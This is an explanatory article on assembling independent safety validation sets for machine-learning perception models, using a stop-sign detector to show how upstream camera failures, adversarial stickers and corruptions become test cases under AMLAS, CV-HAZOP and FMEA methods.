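# Safety validation datasets with adversarial cases and upstream failures, kept separate from training and test data

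## What a safety validation set is

A safety validation set is a collection of test cases that a machine-learning model's developers have never seen. Independent testers run the finished model on it to judge whether the model meets its safety requirements. The model might be a neural network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images, or one that sorts retinal scans by urgency in a hospital. The set differs from an ordinary test set in both its secrecy and its contents. Besides difficult but normal inputs, it can include images like those a faulty camera produces and images that someone has altered to make the model fail.

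### How a network learns from images

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. An HD frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,220,800 numbers. Developers usually build image networks by supervised learning, which starts with people labelling many images with the right answers. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write the labelled examples as pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each answer y comes from an unknown function f(x), and the developers want a function h that approximates f. For a road-sign detector, x is a frame and y is a list of boxes around the signs, with a name for each box.

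The network serves as h and contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets them using examples, without anyone writing a rule for what a stop sign looks like. It runs the examples through the network, computes a loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

Developers have to make decisions about training, such as the size of the network, the size of each weight adjustment and when to stop. They choose by training several versions and comparing them on a second batch of labelled images. This batch has to be separate from the training images because a network can overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of its training images, including noise, and then does badly on new ones. A common remedy is to stop training once the loss on the second batch stops falling.

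Developers use a third set of data for a final check. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, uses a traffic-sign detector as its example. The developers in the example have about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and set aside 20% of each class for this check. They start from a network built for an autonomous truck, train many candidates, and keep those that meet the requirements on the set-aside images. They then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

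### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, a validation set is the data used to choose a model's settings. In safety engineering, validation means showing that a finished product is fit for its intended use. The difference matters because a machine-learning validation set shapes the model, and data that has shaped the model is worth little for safety validation.

People do confuse the two senses of "validation". ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, uses both. In Hawkins's summary of it, developers evaluate a model on a "validation dataset" during design, and "safety validation" later confirms that the system meets its safety requirements in the vehicle. In a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledged that the AI community uses "validation" for curating data or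 tuning a model, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported. The agency asked companies to keep the word for the sense in its device regulations, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. The American College of Radiology (ACR) then told the FDA that the draft itself confused terms. The April 2026 draft of *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), separates the two activities into a chapter on "Model Building and Tuning" and another on "Verification and Validation".

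"Verification" is a third term to distinguish. Engineers usually use it to mean a check against written requirements, which is why AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, uses the term "verification data". The terms correspond as follows.

| Purpose of the data | Machine-learning texts | AMLAS | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the parameters | Training set | Development data | Training data, part of the development data |
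| Choosing settings and comparing versions | Validation set | Development data | Tuning set, part of the development data |
| Checking candidate models before release | Test set | Internal test data | Internal test data |
| Judging the finished model against its safety requirements | No settled name | Verification data | Safety validation set |

### The three sets in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages of work that run in parallel with building a model, from defining its safety requirements to installing it in the larger system. The method is meant mainly for supervised learning on a fixed dataset. The data stage produces three datasets.

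The development team holds the development data and may use it for any purpose. The team also holds the internal test data, which it may use to test every candidate model but not to create one. Other people collect and manage the verification data, and they run a model on it only once the development team considers that model fit for release.

Internal test data is not enough on its own, even though no candidate model has trained on it, because developers use the results to guide their work. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that scores lower than expected on internal test data. Its developers find that it fails more often on images in bright sunlight, so they collect more images of that kind. This is sensible engineering, but the next score on the same test data will tend to overstate the model's performance, because the developers adjusted the model in response to its earlier results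 on that data. Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect, because the top score is usually partly due to luck.

Hawkins and colleagues hide the verification data from developers for a related reason. Developers can always add a known failure to the training set and find a model that gets it right, but that model may still fail on similar images. For example, if they know which foggy stop signs are in the verification set, they can fix those cases without fixing the model's weakness in fog. How far the separation should go depends on what is at stake. Options in the guidance include using data from different hospitals and engineers from separate teams or organisations.

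Development data should be balanced across classes and cover the expected conditions, whereas the testers collect verification data, as Hawkins and colleagues put it, "with the aim of testing the models to breaking point". Their example is a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. The car is meant to handle this situation, but a data set of normal driving is unlikely to include it.

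Paterson and colleagues call this approach an "adversarial mindset". The phrase describes the testers' attitude, and their cases are realistic and involve no attacker. Equipment faults also get limited attention. Hawkins and colleagues mention material on a lens, but for the sign detector, Hawkins assumes that someone else has dealt with errors from random hardware failures. A set that includes upstream failures and attacks therefore keeps AMLAS's separation of data but goes well beyond most of its examples.

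### From lens to network

"Upstream" means anywhere between the scene and the network's input. Much can depend on those stages. For example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.

The camera's lens focuses light from the sign onto the sensor. At 80 metres, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 16 pixels across in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, if the camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view. A smear of mud on the part of the lens that the sign's light passes through can blur all 16 pixels. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, typically under a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and it turns the light at each cell into a number. A dead cell gives the same number whatever the scene.

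The image processor, a chip or program, then fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, corrects brightness and colour, and reduces noise. A wrong setting can wash out the red of the sign across the whole frame. The data link, a cable and the electronics at either end, carries the frame to the vehicle's main computer. A failing link may lose some rows, or the receiver may replace the new frame with an old one, which still looks normal.

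The last stage before the network is preprocessing. Software resizes the frame, evens out the light levels and often rescales each pixel value from 0–255 to 0–1. Shrinking the frame to half its width leaves the sign about 8 pixels wide. A programming error that swaps the red and blue values would turn the sign blue. In Hawkins's design, this stage may also reject frames that are too dark or too noisy, or that show dead pixels, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The most worrying faults are then those that this filter doesn't catch.

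The network receives the resulting numbers, including any errors introduced along the way. Its output goes to a database of nearby objects, then to the software that makes driving decisions, and finally to the brakes.

Which components count as upstream depends on what is being tested. Hawkins treats preprocessing as part of the AI system, so a test of that system starts with the raw camera frame. If only the network is being tested, preprocessing is upstream and its errors are among the possible faults.

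### Corruptions, adversarial examples and assurance cases

A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise or missing rows, that is not designed to fool a particular model. Upstream failures and ordinary weather both cause corruptions. Testers can apply a corruption to a thousand images without access to the model.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed or chosen so that a model gets it wrong. They use the model, or at least some knowledge of how it behaves, to guide the choice. The change might be a pattern of pixel values too faint for a person to notice, or a sticker on a sign. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, list adversarial vulnerabilities and overfitting among the technology's inherent weaknesses, for which testers should create explicit tests.

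The results serve as evidence in an assurance case (AMLAS calls it a safety case), which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim, such as that the detector meets its stop-sign requirement in the defined environment, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. A good score on held-back data supports one of these smaller claims. The AMLAS pattern also requires claims that the testing was independent of development, that the data was sufficient for the requirement, and that the test platform was close enough to the real one. The UK Government cautions in *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that assurance guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety.

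### What an ordinary test set misses

Suppose the developers shuffle all their images and set aside a fifth of them. The score on that fifth is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more images from the same collection. It is an average, and rare events hardly move an average. If a fraction p of the frames come from a faulty camera, the overall error rate is

(1 − p) × (error rate without the fault) + p × (error rate with the fault).

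If one frame in 10,000 has a badly smeared lens and the model fails on every such frame, the smear adds about 0.01 percentage points to the overall error. Hawkins's developers set aside roughly 10,400 images, which would contain about one smeared frame at that rate. Often they would contain none, because people who prepare training data tend to throw out damaged images before dividing the rest.

The coverage is thin even without faults. Hawkins and colleagues consider 43 sign classes, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The 10,400 test images are too few to include one of each.

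Faults also persist from one image to the next, which a score over single images does not measure. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera at 30 frames a second takes about 170 pictures. If the detector misses 5% of them at random, it still gives the driving software more than 160 detections of the sign, which is ample evidence. But a smear that stays in front of the sign can prevent detection in many consecutive pictures. Testers have to create a disturbance to learn how much of it a model can tolerate. In Hawkins's example, they added increasing amounts of haze to images and found that the chosen model met its required score up to a level of 0.5 on their haze scale.

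Attacks are even further from anything a random sample contains, because an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of equal size w, and every pixel value changes by a small amount ε, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score moves by roughly εw√n. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the score the same way, which moves it by εwn, or √n times as far. For an HD frame, √n is about 2,500. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, so this figure can't be used to predict how any particular network will behave, but the calculation explains how a model can tolerate random noise and still fail under a chosen pattern of the same strength.

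## Deciding which cases belong in the set

Testers could put almost any image into a safety validation set, so they need a way to choose. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) starts with the input domain, I, which contains every input a model can accept. For a network that takes HD frames, I contains every combination of 6,220,800 pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. Three overlapping subsets of I matter for safety. The operational domain, O, contains the inputs the model may receive in its intended use. The failure domain, F, contains those it may receive when something else in the system has failed. The adversarial domain, A, contains those it may receive when someone is attacking it.

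Ashmore and colleagues distinguish O from F by cause. O covers effects of the environment, and F covers states of the system. They put a fly on the camera lens in O and a crack in the lens in F, although both can block the same part of the picture.

One image can belong to two domains. A bored teenager and an attacker might paint the same shape on a stop sign, so the image belongs in both O and A. A dead sensor and a hacked data link can both deliver an all-black frame, which belongs in both F and A. The overlap does no harm as long as the testers record both causes.

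It is less clear how complete the set has to be. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say verification data should have the same properties as training data, including balance between classes and complete coverage. AMLAS, as Paterson and colleagues describe it, requires balance and completeness only for development data. The two positions are compatible if testers apply completeness to a list of case types, such as "crack across the stop sign". The set then needs images for every type on the list, in whatever proportions are useful.

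### Malfunctions and performance limits

Carmakers make a similar distinction between two safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It does not cover a working detector that misses an object, according to Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. That problem falls under ISO/PAS 21448, which later became ISO 21448. In that standard, a functional insufficiency is a weakness inherent in the system, and a triggering event is a set of conditions that exposes it. For example, if a detector performs poorly in glare, a low sun can make it miss a stop sign even though no part is broken.

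O roughly corresponds to ISO 21448 and F to ISO 26262. But a network's response to a cracked lens involves both standards, because the crack is a malfunction, while the network's failure to cope with it looks more like an insufficiency. If separate teams handle the two standards, the hardware team may work out how often lenses crack and the perception team may test the network with an undamaged camera, without either team testing the network with a cracked lens.

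Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) classify cases differently in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, their study of stereo vision (estimating depth from two cameras). They sort test cases by what the software should do with them. Positive cases should give it no trouble, and border cases are hard but should still produce meaningful output. In negative cases, they expect the software to fail in a well-defined way, such as by marking part of its output as invalid. They list a cracked lens and a lens with dried mud on it as negative cases, although by Ashmore and colleagues' reasoning the mud would go in O with the fly. They admit that the line between border and negative cases can depend on the application.

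Willers and colleagues group noise, bad weather and adversarial examples under the "brittleness" of neural networks, because all of them expose the same weakness in the model. They also want developers to allow for predictable changes such as sensor ageing. A sensor with three dead pixels has aged normally and one with 30,000 has failed, so someone has to choose how many dead pixels count as a failure.

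Testers can record the cause of a case and its expected response separately, without having to settle these disagreements. They need the cause to create the images and the expected response to score them.

### Working back from the network

Ashmore and colleagues recommend going through the system architecture systematically to find the failures that belong in F. Engineers can start at the network's input and work back through the preprocessing, the data link, the image processor and the sensor to the lens, asking what each stage might deliver if it failed. They may already have much of the answer in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail.

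They then follow each fault forward again, because later stages can change its appearance. If a loose lens blurs the picture, for example, the image processor may sharpen it and leave bright halos around the edges. The case type should describe the frame that reaches the network, including the halos. Some faults look the same by the time they reach the network. A frozen sensor and a stalled data link can both deliver the same old frame repeatedly, so they form one case type with two causes.

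Next, the engineers remove failures that the system already blocks. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a camera that fails its built-in test, after which the system may stop passing its images to the model. Engineers can easily remove too much at this step. A self-test that runs only when the car starts will miss a lens that cracks on the road. A filter that rejects very dark frames lets through frames just above its limit, which are among the most useful cases to include. Detection can also take time. If a check reacts only after ten bad frames, the model receives all ten. At 30 frames a second, a car going 50 km/h travels about 4.6 metres in that time.

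Each fault removed from the set needs a written reason for its removal and some evidence that the protection against it works. The removed faults are still useful for testing that protection.

### HAZOP and CV-HAZOP

People listing the ways a lens can fail may run out of ideas after cracks and dirt. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, helps them find more. A team divides a system into parts, lists the parameters that describe each part, and combines every parameter with a fixed set of guide words. For the flow through a pipe, "no", "more" and "reverse" might suggest a blockage, a valve stuck open and liquid running backwards.

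In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision. They chose HAZOP over FMEA because it works for systems about which people know little at the start, and because the guide words are a source of ideas. They describe vision as a flow of information from a scene to an algorithm, and a hazard as anything that causes some of that information to be lost. Their model has seven locations:

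- light sources
- the medium, such as air or fog
- individual objects
- interactions between objects
- the camera's optics and mechanics
- the camera's electronics
- the algorithm

Each location has its own parameters. For the medium, they include transparency and the particles in it. Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP, and Zendel and colleagues adapted or added the other ten to cover space and time. These are some of the results:

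| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects: positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
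| Camera electronics: exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in the dark |

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger reported that nine vision experts spent a year working through the 884 combinations of 52 parameters and 17 guide words. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the final list had 947 entries.

The list is generic, so testers have to select what applies to their system. For a trial on stereo vision, six experts reviewed all 947 entries. They rejected 552 and could not decide 106 from the images alone, which left 289 hazards. They then looked for these in three widely used test collections. KITTI, a set of road scenes, contained the most, with 76, about a quarter. Many effects involving several light sources, the medium or the sensor were missing from all three, so a team that relies on existing images is likely to have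 too few upstream failures.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards on the list affect error rates. They outlined the affected areas and ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate over the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the collection. The results on KITTI were erratic because it lacked correct answers for many pixels.

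Different people read the same entry in the list in different ways, so Zendel and colleagues (2017) rewrote the relevant entries as precise descriptions of what a test image must contain, and merged duplicates. "Fog", for instance, became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance from the camera. This gave 117 entries for stereo vision, and they found no example of 50 of them in any of the collections they examined. A team that finds a gap can use an entry like this as instructions for making the missing image.

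Willers and colleagues doubt that people can spot a network's difficult cases in advance. A network works on pixel values rather than the objects, weather and light that people see, so a frame that looks ordinary to a person may be far from anything in the training data. The stereo results only partly answer this doubt, because the algorithms in the first trial were not neural networks. The 2017 study did include one, and it too did worse on the images with hazards. Willers and colleagues would keep the list that people draw up and then search the raw data for gaps. One way is to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short series of numbers, and look for missing cases in the compressed data.

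### Threat analysis

Testers use CV-HAZOP to search for things that can go wrong without an attacker. To fill A, they have to consider people who want the model to fail. They do this with a threat analysis, which produces a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

To choose adversarial cases, it also helps to follow the route from scene to network and ask who could interfere at each point. Anyone can stick a printed pattern on a road sign. Willers and colleagues consider such patches the most relevant attack on vehicles, because the attacker changes the road and does not have to break into a car. One altered sign can affect every car that passes. To put a sticker on the lens, an attacker has to reach the vehicle. To alter frames on the data link, they need access to its electronics or software, but they can then choose every pixel.

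Attackers may also have different aims, such as making the car miss a sign, making it see one that isn't there, or stopping the software from working at all. Ashmore and colleagues mention inputs that cause a not-a-number (NaN) error. Suppose the preprocessing subtracts a frame's average brightness from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the pixels vary. In a frame of a single colour, every pixel equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The program then divides zero by zero, which gives NaN, and almost any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. The detector may end up with no usable output, or with an empty list of signs, as if the road had none.

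As with failures, testers can leave out attacks that the system blocks. If the camera signs each frame cryptographically and the computer checks the signature, someone with access to the cable can't alter a frame undetected. Other attacks are possible but belong in a different test because they don't require fooling the sign detector. For example, someone who has taken over the main computer can send commands directly to the brakes. Testers list the remaining case types with the threat model for each, and choose the attack methods later, when they build the images.

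### What the model should do

Each case type also needs an expected response, which may be the right answer, a degraded answer, or a refusal with a fault signal. These responses correspond loosely to the positive, border and negative cases in Zendel et al.

For most adversarial examples, the only reasonable expectation is that the system gives the right answer. Ashmore and colleagues define adversarial inputs as ones that a person would classify correctly, so the right answer for a stop sign with a small patterned sticker is still "stop sign".

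A degraded answer is worse than normal but still usable, and testers have to say in advance how much worse it may be. For example, a crack might blur distant signs so that the detector finds them at 30 metres instead of 80. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so gentle braking that takes 80 metres from 50 km/h takes about 29 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. Detection at 30 metres may therefore be good enough if the system detects the blur and has already slowed the car to 30 km/h.

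Many detectors have no way to refuse an input. They return a list of boxes, which is empty both when the road has no signs and when the camera can't see any. Low confidence scores are not a safe substitute for refusal. Willers and colleagues point out that networks tend to be overconfident, and that common types can give arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from their training data. Testers may therefore have to run these cases on the network together with a monitor that can raise a fault signal.

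The original label can't always serve as the expected response. Suppose testers take a labelled photograph of a stop sign and blank out the rows of pixels that contain it. If they keep the label, they will score an empty output as a miss and a box in the right place as a success, even though that box could only be a guess based on the rest of the junction. If they delete the label, they will score an empty output as correct, although the sign is still standing there and the car still has to stop. The expected response should be a signal from the network, or its monitor, that part of the scene isn't visible.

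Partly hidden signs also need a rule. Paterson and colleagues require labellers to draw the box around the whole sign, even if something covers part of it. That works for their examples, in which at most half the sign is hidden, but somewhere beyond half the label stops being fair. One way to find that limit is to show the altered frames to people who haven't seen the originals. If they can't find the sign either, the case calls for a refusal.

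The source of the labels also matters. In the KITTI images, a laser scanner provided the correct distances. Zendel and colleagues found that many of the conditions that caused problems for the cameras, such as reflections and very dark materials, also caused problems for the scanner. The scanner supplied distances for 45.7% of pixels overall but only 37.4% in the areas with hazards. Labels are safer if people make them before adding a fault to an image, or if they come from a source the fault can't affect.

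### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues give their detector three safety requirements. The first, SR1, is the 95% rule for stop signs within 80 metres. SR2 allows false alarms in less than 1% of frames when there is no stop sign on the planned route. SR3 requires the detector's estimate of a sign's position to be within 1.2 metres of the true position.

The developers combine these into one target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the signs (recall) and reports fewer false ones (precision). A detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Because overlap is measured in pixels, the developers also have to show that a model that breaks the 1.2-metre rule would fail on overlap.

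Another requirement is that the model reach 0.90 across a table of conditions. The first six rows below come from that table, and their expected response follows from the requirement. The remaining rows illustrate how testers might extend the table to F and A.

| Domain | What changes | Levels | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Rain | None, low, medium, high | Right answer |
| Operational | Fog | None, low, medium, high | Right answer |
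| Operational | Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | Right answer |
| Operational | Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | Right answer |
| Operational | Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | Right answer |
| Operational | Damage | None, minor, severe | Right answer |
| Failure | Crack in the lens | Beside the sign | Right answer |
| Failure | Crack in the lens | Blurring the sign | Detection at a shorter distance, with a warning |
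| Failure | Rows missing from the frame | Covering the whole sign | Refusal with a fault signal |
| Failure | Repeated old frame | Up to 2 repeats | Right answer |
| Failure | Repeated old frame | 3 or more repeats | Refusal with a fault signal |
| Failure | Red and blue swapped | Whole frame | Right answer or a fault signal |
| Adversarial | Patterned sticker on a stop sign | Small, large | Right answer |
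| Adversarial | Pattern on a wall that imitates a stop sign to the network | Near the road, far from it | No stop sign reported |
| Adversarial | Uniform frame that causes a NaN error | Any colour | Refusal with a fault signal |

The limit of two repeated frames comes from SR3, if the detector reports positions relative to the car. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves 0.46 metres between frames. After two repeats, the sign's reported position is out by 0.93 metres, which is within SR3's limit, but after three it is out by 1.39 metres, which is not. The network can't detect a repeat from a single frame, but software that checks frame numbers or times could, so testers have to include that software in the test.

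A repeated frame can also break SR2. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met SR2 would report a false sign every three or four seconds on average, so the driving software has to ignore isolated detections. But if the camera freezes on a picture of a stop sign, the sign stays in every frame after the car has passed it.

The six original rows also need some interpretation. "Severe" damage could mean a bent sign or one with no paint left, and a score of 0.90 is a fair target only for signs that someone could still read. Paterson and colleagues add images to the verification set at the extremes of each range, as well as combinations that have been difficult for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together. Testers could also combine rows from different domains. For example, a cracked lens may spread the glare from a low sun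 across the sign.

### Gaps in the list

Ashmore and colleagues called completeness an open challenge in all three domains. For the failure domain, F, they thought engineers could understand what to cover by examining the architecture, but producing the images was difficult. Collecting images from broken equipment in use is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers usually have to alter good images, and the researchers knew of no settled way to verify the altered images.

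Adversarial cases are hard to list in full. Testers can try the known ways of making adversarial examples, along with inputs crafted to cause errors such as NaN, but a model that withstands them all may still fail against a method nobody has thought of yet.

Later work has helped more with finding images than with either of these problems. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) uses classifiers to recognise visual hazards in raw recordings and select frames for difficult test sets. This saves people from searching through hours of video, but the classifiers can find a fault only if the recordings contain it.

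For small changes to an image, mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling. Paterson and colleagues describe methods that can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's output for a given image. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. However, they report that these methods can't yet handle networks as large as many used in industry. A proof about small changes also doesn't cover stickers, which change a few pixels a lot.

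In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still considered how to justify data requirements on safety grounds an open question, and thought completeness in the operational domain needed further research. For now, a list of case types depends on the people who draw it up, and they should expect to revise it. Zendel and colleagues planned to update CV-HAZOP with what people learned from tests and from systems already in operation.

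## Building cases from upstream failures

To include a cracked lens in the set, testers need pictures taken through one, or pictures that look as if they were. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a good place to start. It lists the ways each component can fail, the possible causes of each failure, and its effects on the rest of the system. Engineers then rank the failures by risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences, and deal with the worst first. Testers mostly use the effects, because these describe what the network will receive.

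### The failures of one camera

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a camera at the front of a car. They divided the camera into five components: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter (the mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor), the image sensor and the image signal processor. They list 26 failures, each with the affected component's input and output. In a dead-pixel failure, for example, the image sensor takes in light and outputs defective raw data.

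They also classify each failure's effect on the camera's output as "altered image" or "no image". Some failures can have both effects. Ice on the lens alters the image, whereas ice that damages the camera body can stop the camera altogether. An altered image can go straight into a safety validation set. If there is no image, testers have to find out what the receiving software does. It might pass on a black frame, repeat the last good frame, or send nothing, leaving the network with no input.

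Ceccarelli and Secci could not rank the failures by risk because they had no data to estimate credible ratings. To measure how the failures affect software that relies on the camera, they excluded those that produce no image, those with unpredictable effects (such as heat) and a few that were very rare or did not suit their images. They also merged failures that look alike. They reproduced the remaining 15 types at various strengths and in various patterns, making 130 configurations. Of these, 36 are for dirt, 25 for blur and only one for flare, so an average over all 130 would depend heavily on dirt and blur.

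### Which failures cost the most accuracy

The researchers applied every configuration to driving images from KITTI and ran six object detectors on the results. Four of the detectors use one camera, and the researchers retrained these without the 480 test images. The other two use a stereo pair, and for these the researchers damaged only one camera's picture, on 500 images. They scored each detector by its average precision for cars, requiring an overlap of at least 70%.

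These are the results for the four single-camera detectors:

| Failure | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| None | 86–89% |
| Dead pixels (up to 500) | At most about 4 points lower |
| Banding (faint parallel lines) | At most about 4 points lower |
| Dirt on the lens | 84–88% on average, 74–78% with the worst pattern |
| Broken lens | 82–87% on average, 60–72% with the worst pattern |
| Flare | 27–32 points lower |
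| Raindrops | 67–74% on average, 21–41% with the worst pattern |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | 23–56% in the mildest setting, 1–14% in the harshest |
| Missing Bayer filter | Below 10% |

Chromatic aberration leaves coloured fringes around objects because a lens bends different colours by different amounts. The image processor normally removes these fringes. Surprisingly, they did more damage than a broken lens, and an FMEA based on how bad the pictures look to a person could easily have ranked them near the bottom.

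The measured damage also depends on which output the testers choose. When one camera had the mildest chromatic aberration, the stereo detector DSGN's score fell from 90% to 58% for boxes on the image and from 71% to about 1% for boxes in three-dimensional space. A test that measured only boxes on the image would miss most of this failure, which matters for a stop-sign detector that has to locate a sign to within 1.2 metres.

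Some of the results reflect how a fault was simulated more than the fault itself. All four single-camera detectors scored 0% on images without demosaicing, the step that fills in the missing colours at each pixel. But Ceccarelli and Secci simulated this failure by doubling the height and width of the image, and some detectors can't process an image of that size. Small differences can also mislead. A black vertical line through one camera's image raised another stereo detector's three-dimensional score from 58% to 63%, but this doesn't show that the line helps detection.

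The researchers also tested whether camera failures would cause crashes, using a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The agent is a network that plans a path from one camera image and the car's speed. It drove 150 routes with clean images and 150 with each of 17 failures, 2,700 runs in all. It had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding. The worst failures were black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens, although most of the broken-lens patterns had barely affected the detectors. Most collisions happened on turns. On straight roads, the agent sometimes reached its destination with a completely black image because the car kept going forward and nothing was in the way. Tests that count successful runs therefore need routes that a car cannot complete without a working camera.

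### Faults that last for many frames

A crack stays in a lens until someone replaces it, and a loose cable may cut out for two seconds and then recover. Testers need sequences of frames to reproduce either. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a classification of sensor faults and a free toolkit for fault injection, which means reproducing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. It works on recorded data from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The toolkit has 94 routines, which the researchers sort by the root cause of the fault:

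| Category | Example in a camera | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Broken lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Mud on the protective window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Wrong correction for lens distortion | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lower half of the frame missing | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Condensation in a broken lens | 3 | 3 | 3 |

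A synergistic fault is a combination of faults in which one makes another worse. Possenti and colleagues place such combinations where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 meet.

Any fault that can vary in strength can be mild, moderate, severe or extreme. A few of the settings for these severities follow physical formulas, and the rest are rules of thumb. For lidar in fog, the toolkit multiplies the strength of an echo from distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ describes how much light the fog removes per metre and the 2 accounts for the return trip. It also deletes echoes from beyond 3.912/σ, the distance at which contrast has dropped to 2%. If σ is 0.02 per metre, an echo from 50 metres keeps about 14% of its strength, and the toolkit deletes all echoes from beyond 196 metres.

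The toolkit adds faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. Testers can specify each burst or have the toolkit place bursts at random until a chosen share of the frames is faulty. Gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen from mild to extreme. The toolkit leaves some clean frames at the beginning and end of the recording. Each frame receives at most one fault, so the toolkit can't combine faults except through its few synergistic routines.

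A lens crack keeps the same shape and position throughout a burst of frames, while other faults change from frame to frame. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a framework for testing how robots work out their position from camera images, also keeps a dirt pattern fixed. Dirt that moved with every frame would cause only scattered misses, which are much less dangerous.

For every frame, the toolkit records the fault, the component, the severity, the burst and the random seeds in a manifest file. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same seed, so anyone with the clean frames, the toolkit and the manifest can regenerate every corrupted frame exactly.

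The toolkit's main weakness is that nobody has checked its severity levels against real broken hardware. Possenti and colleagues leave that check, and a comparison with real rain and snow, to future work. They illustrate the faults on single frames and do not report how any perception model performs on the altered images. All the camera routines alter finished images, even for faults that begin in the lens or sensor. A detector that works with the toolkit's "severe" crack may still fail behind an ordinary crack in a real lens. Possenti and colleagues advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures.

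### From a clean frame to a test item

The list of case types might include a dead column of pixels across a stop sign. Such faults do occur; *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) mentions a defect in one type of sensor that shows up as a dark column.

The testers start with a recording that the developers have never had, in which a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. The recording has 170 frames and begins when the sign is about 80 metres away and 16 pixels wide. People label the sign in the clean frames. The testers then pick a pixel column that crosses the sign in the first frame.

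A dead column occurs in the sensor, where each cell measures only one colour, and the image processor then spreads the damage during demosaicing. Painting a black line on the finished frames, as Ceccarelli and Secci did, is easier but leaves out this spread.

In a typical Bayer filter, columns of red and green cells alternate with columns of green and blue cells. Suppose a red-and-green column dies and all its cells read 0. The sign's true colour is red 200, green 40, blue 40. A simple demosaicing program fills in each missing colour by averaging the nearest cells of that colour. In the dead column, red falls to 0 and green to between 0 and 20, but blue stays at 40 because it comes from the columns on either side. In those columns, the program averages a dead red cell with a live one, so red falls from 200 to 100. The result is a dark blue line with a dull red line on each side. It covers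 3 of the sign's 16 columns, whereas the painted line is black and covers one.

The difference remains after preprocessing. If the software halves the frame's width by averaging pairs of pixels, the painted line lowers red from 200 to 100 in one of the sign's eight remaining columns. The real fault lowers it to 50 in one column and 150 in the next, a total loss twice as large.

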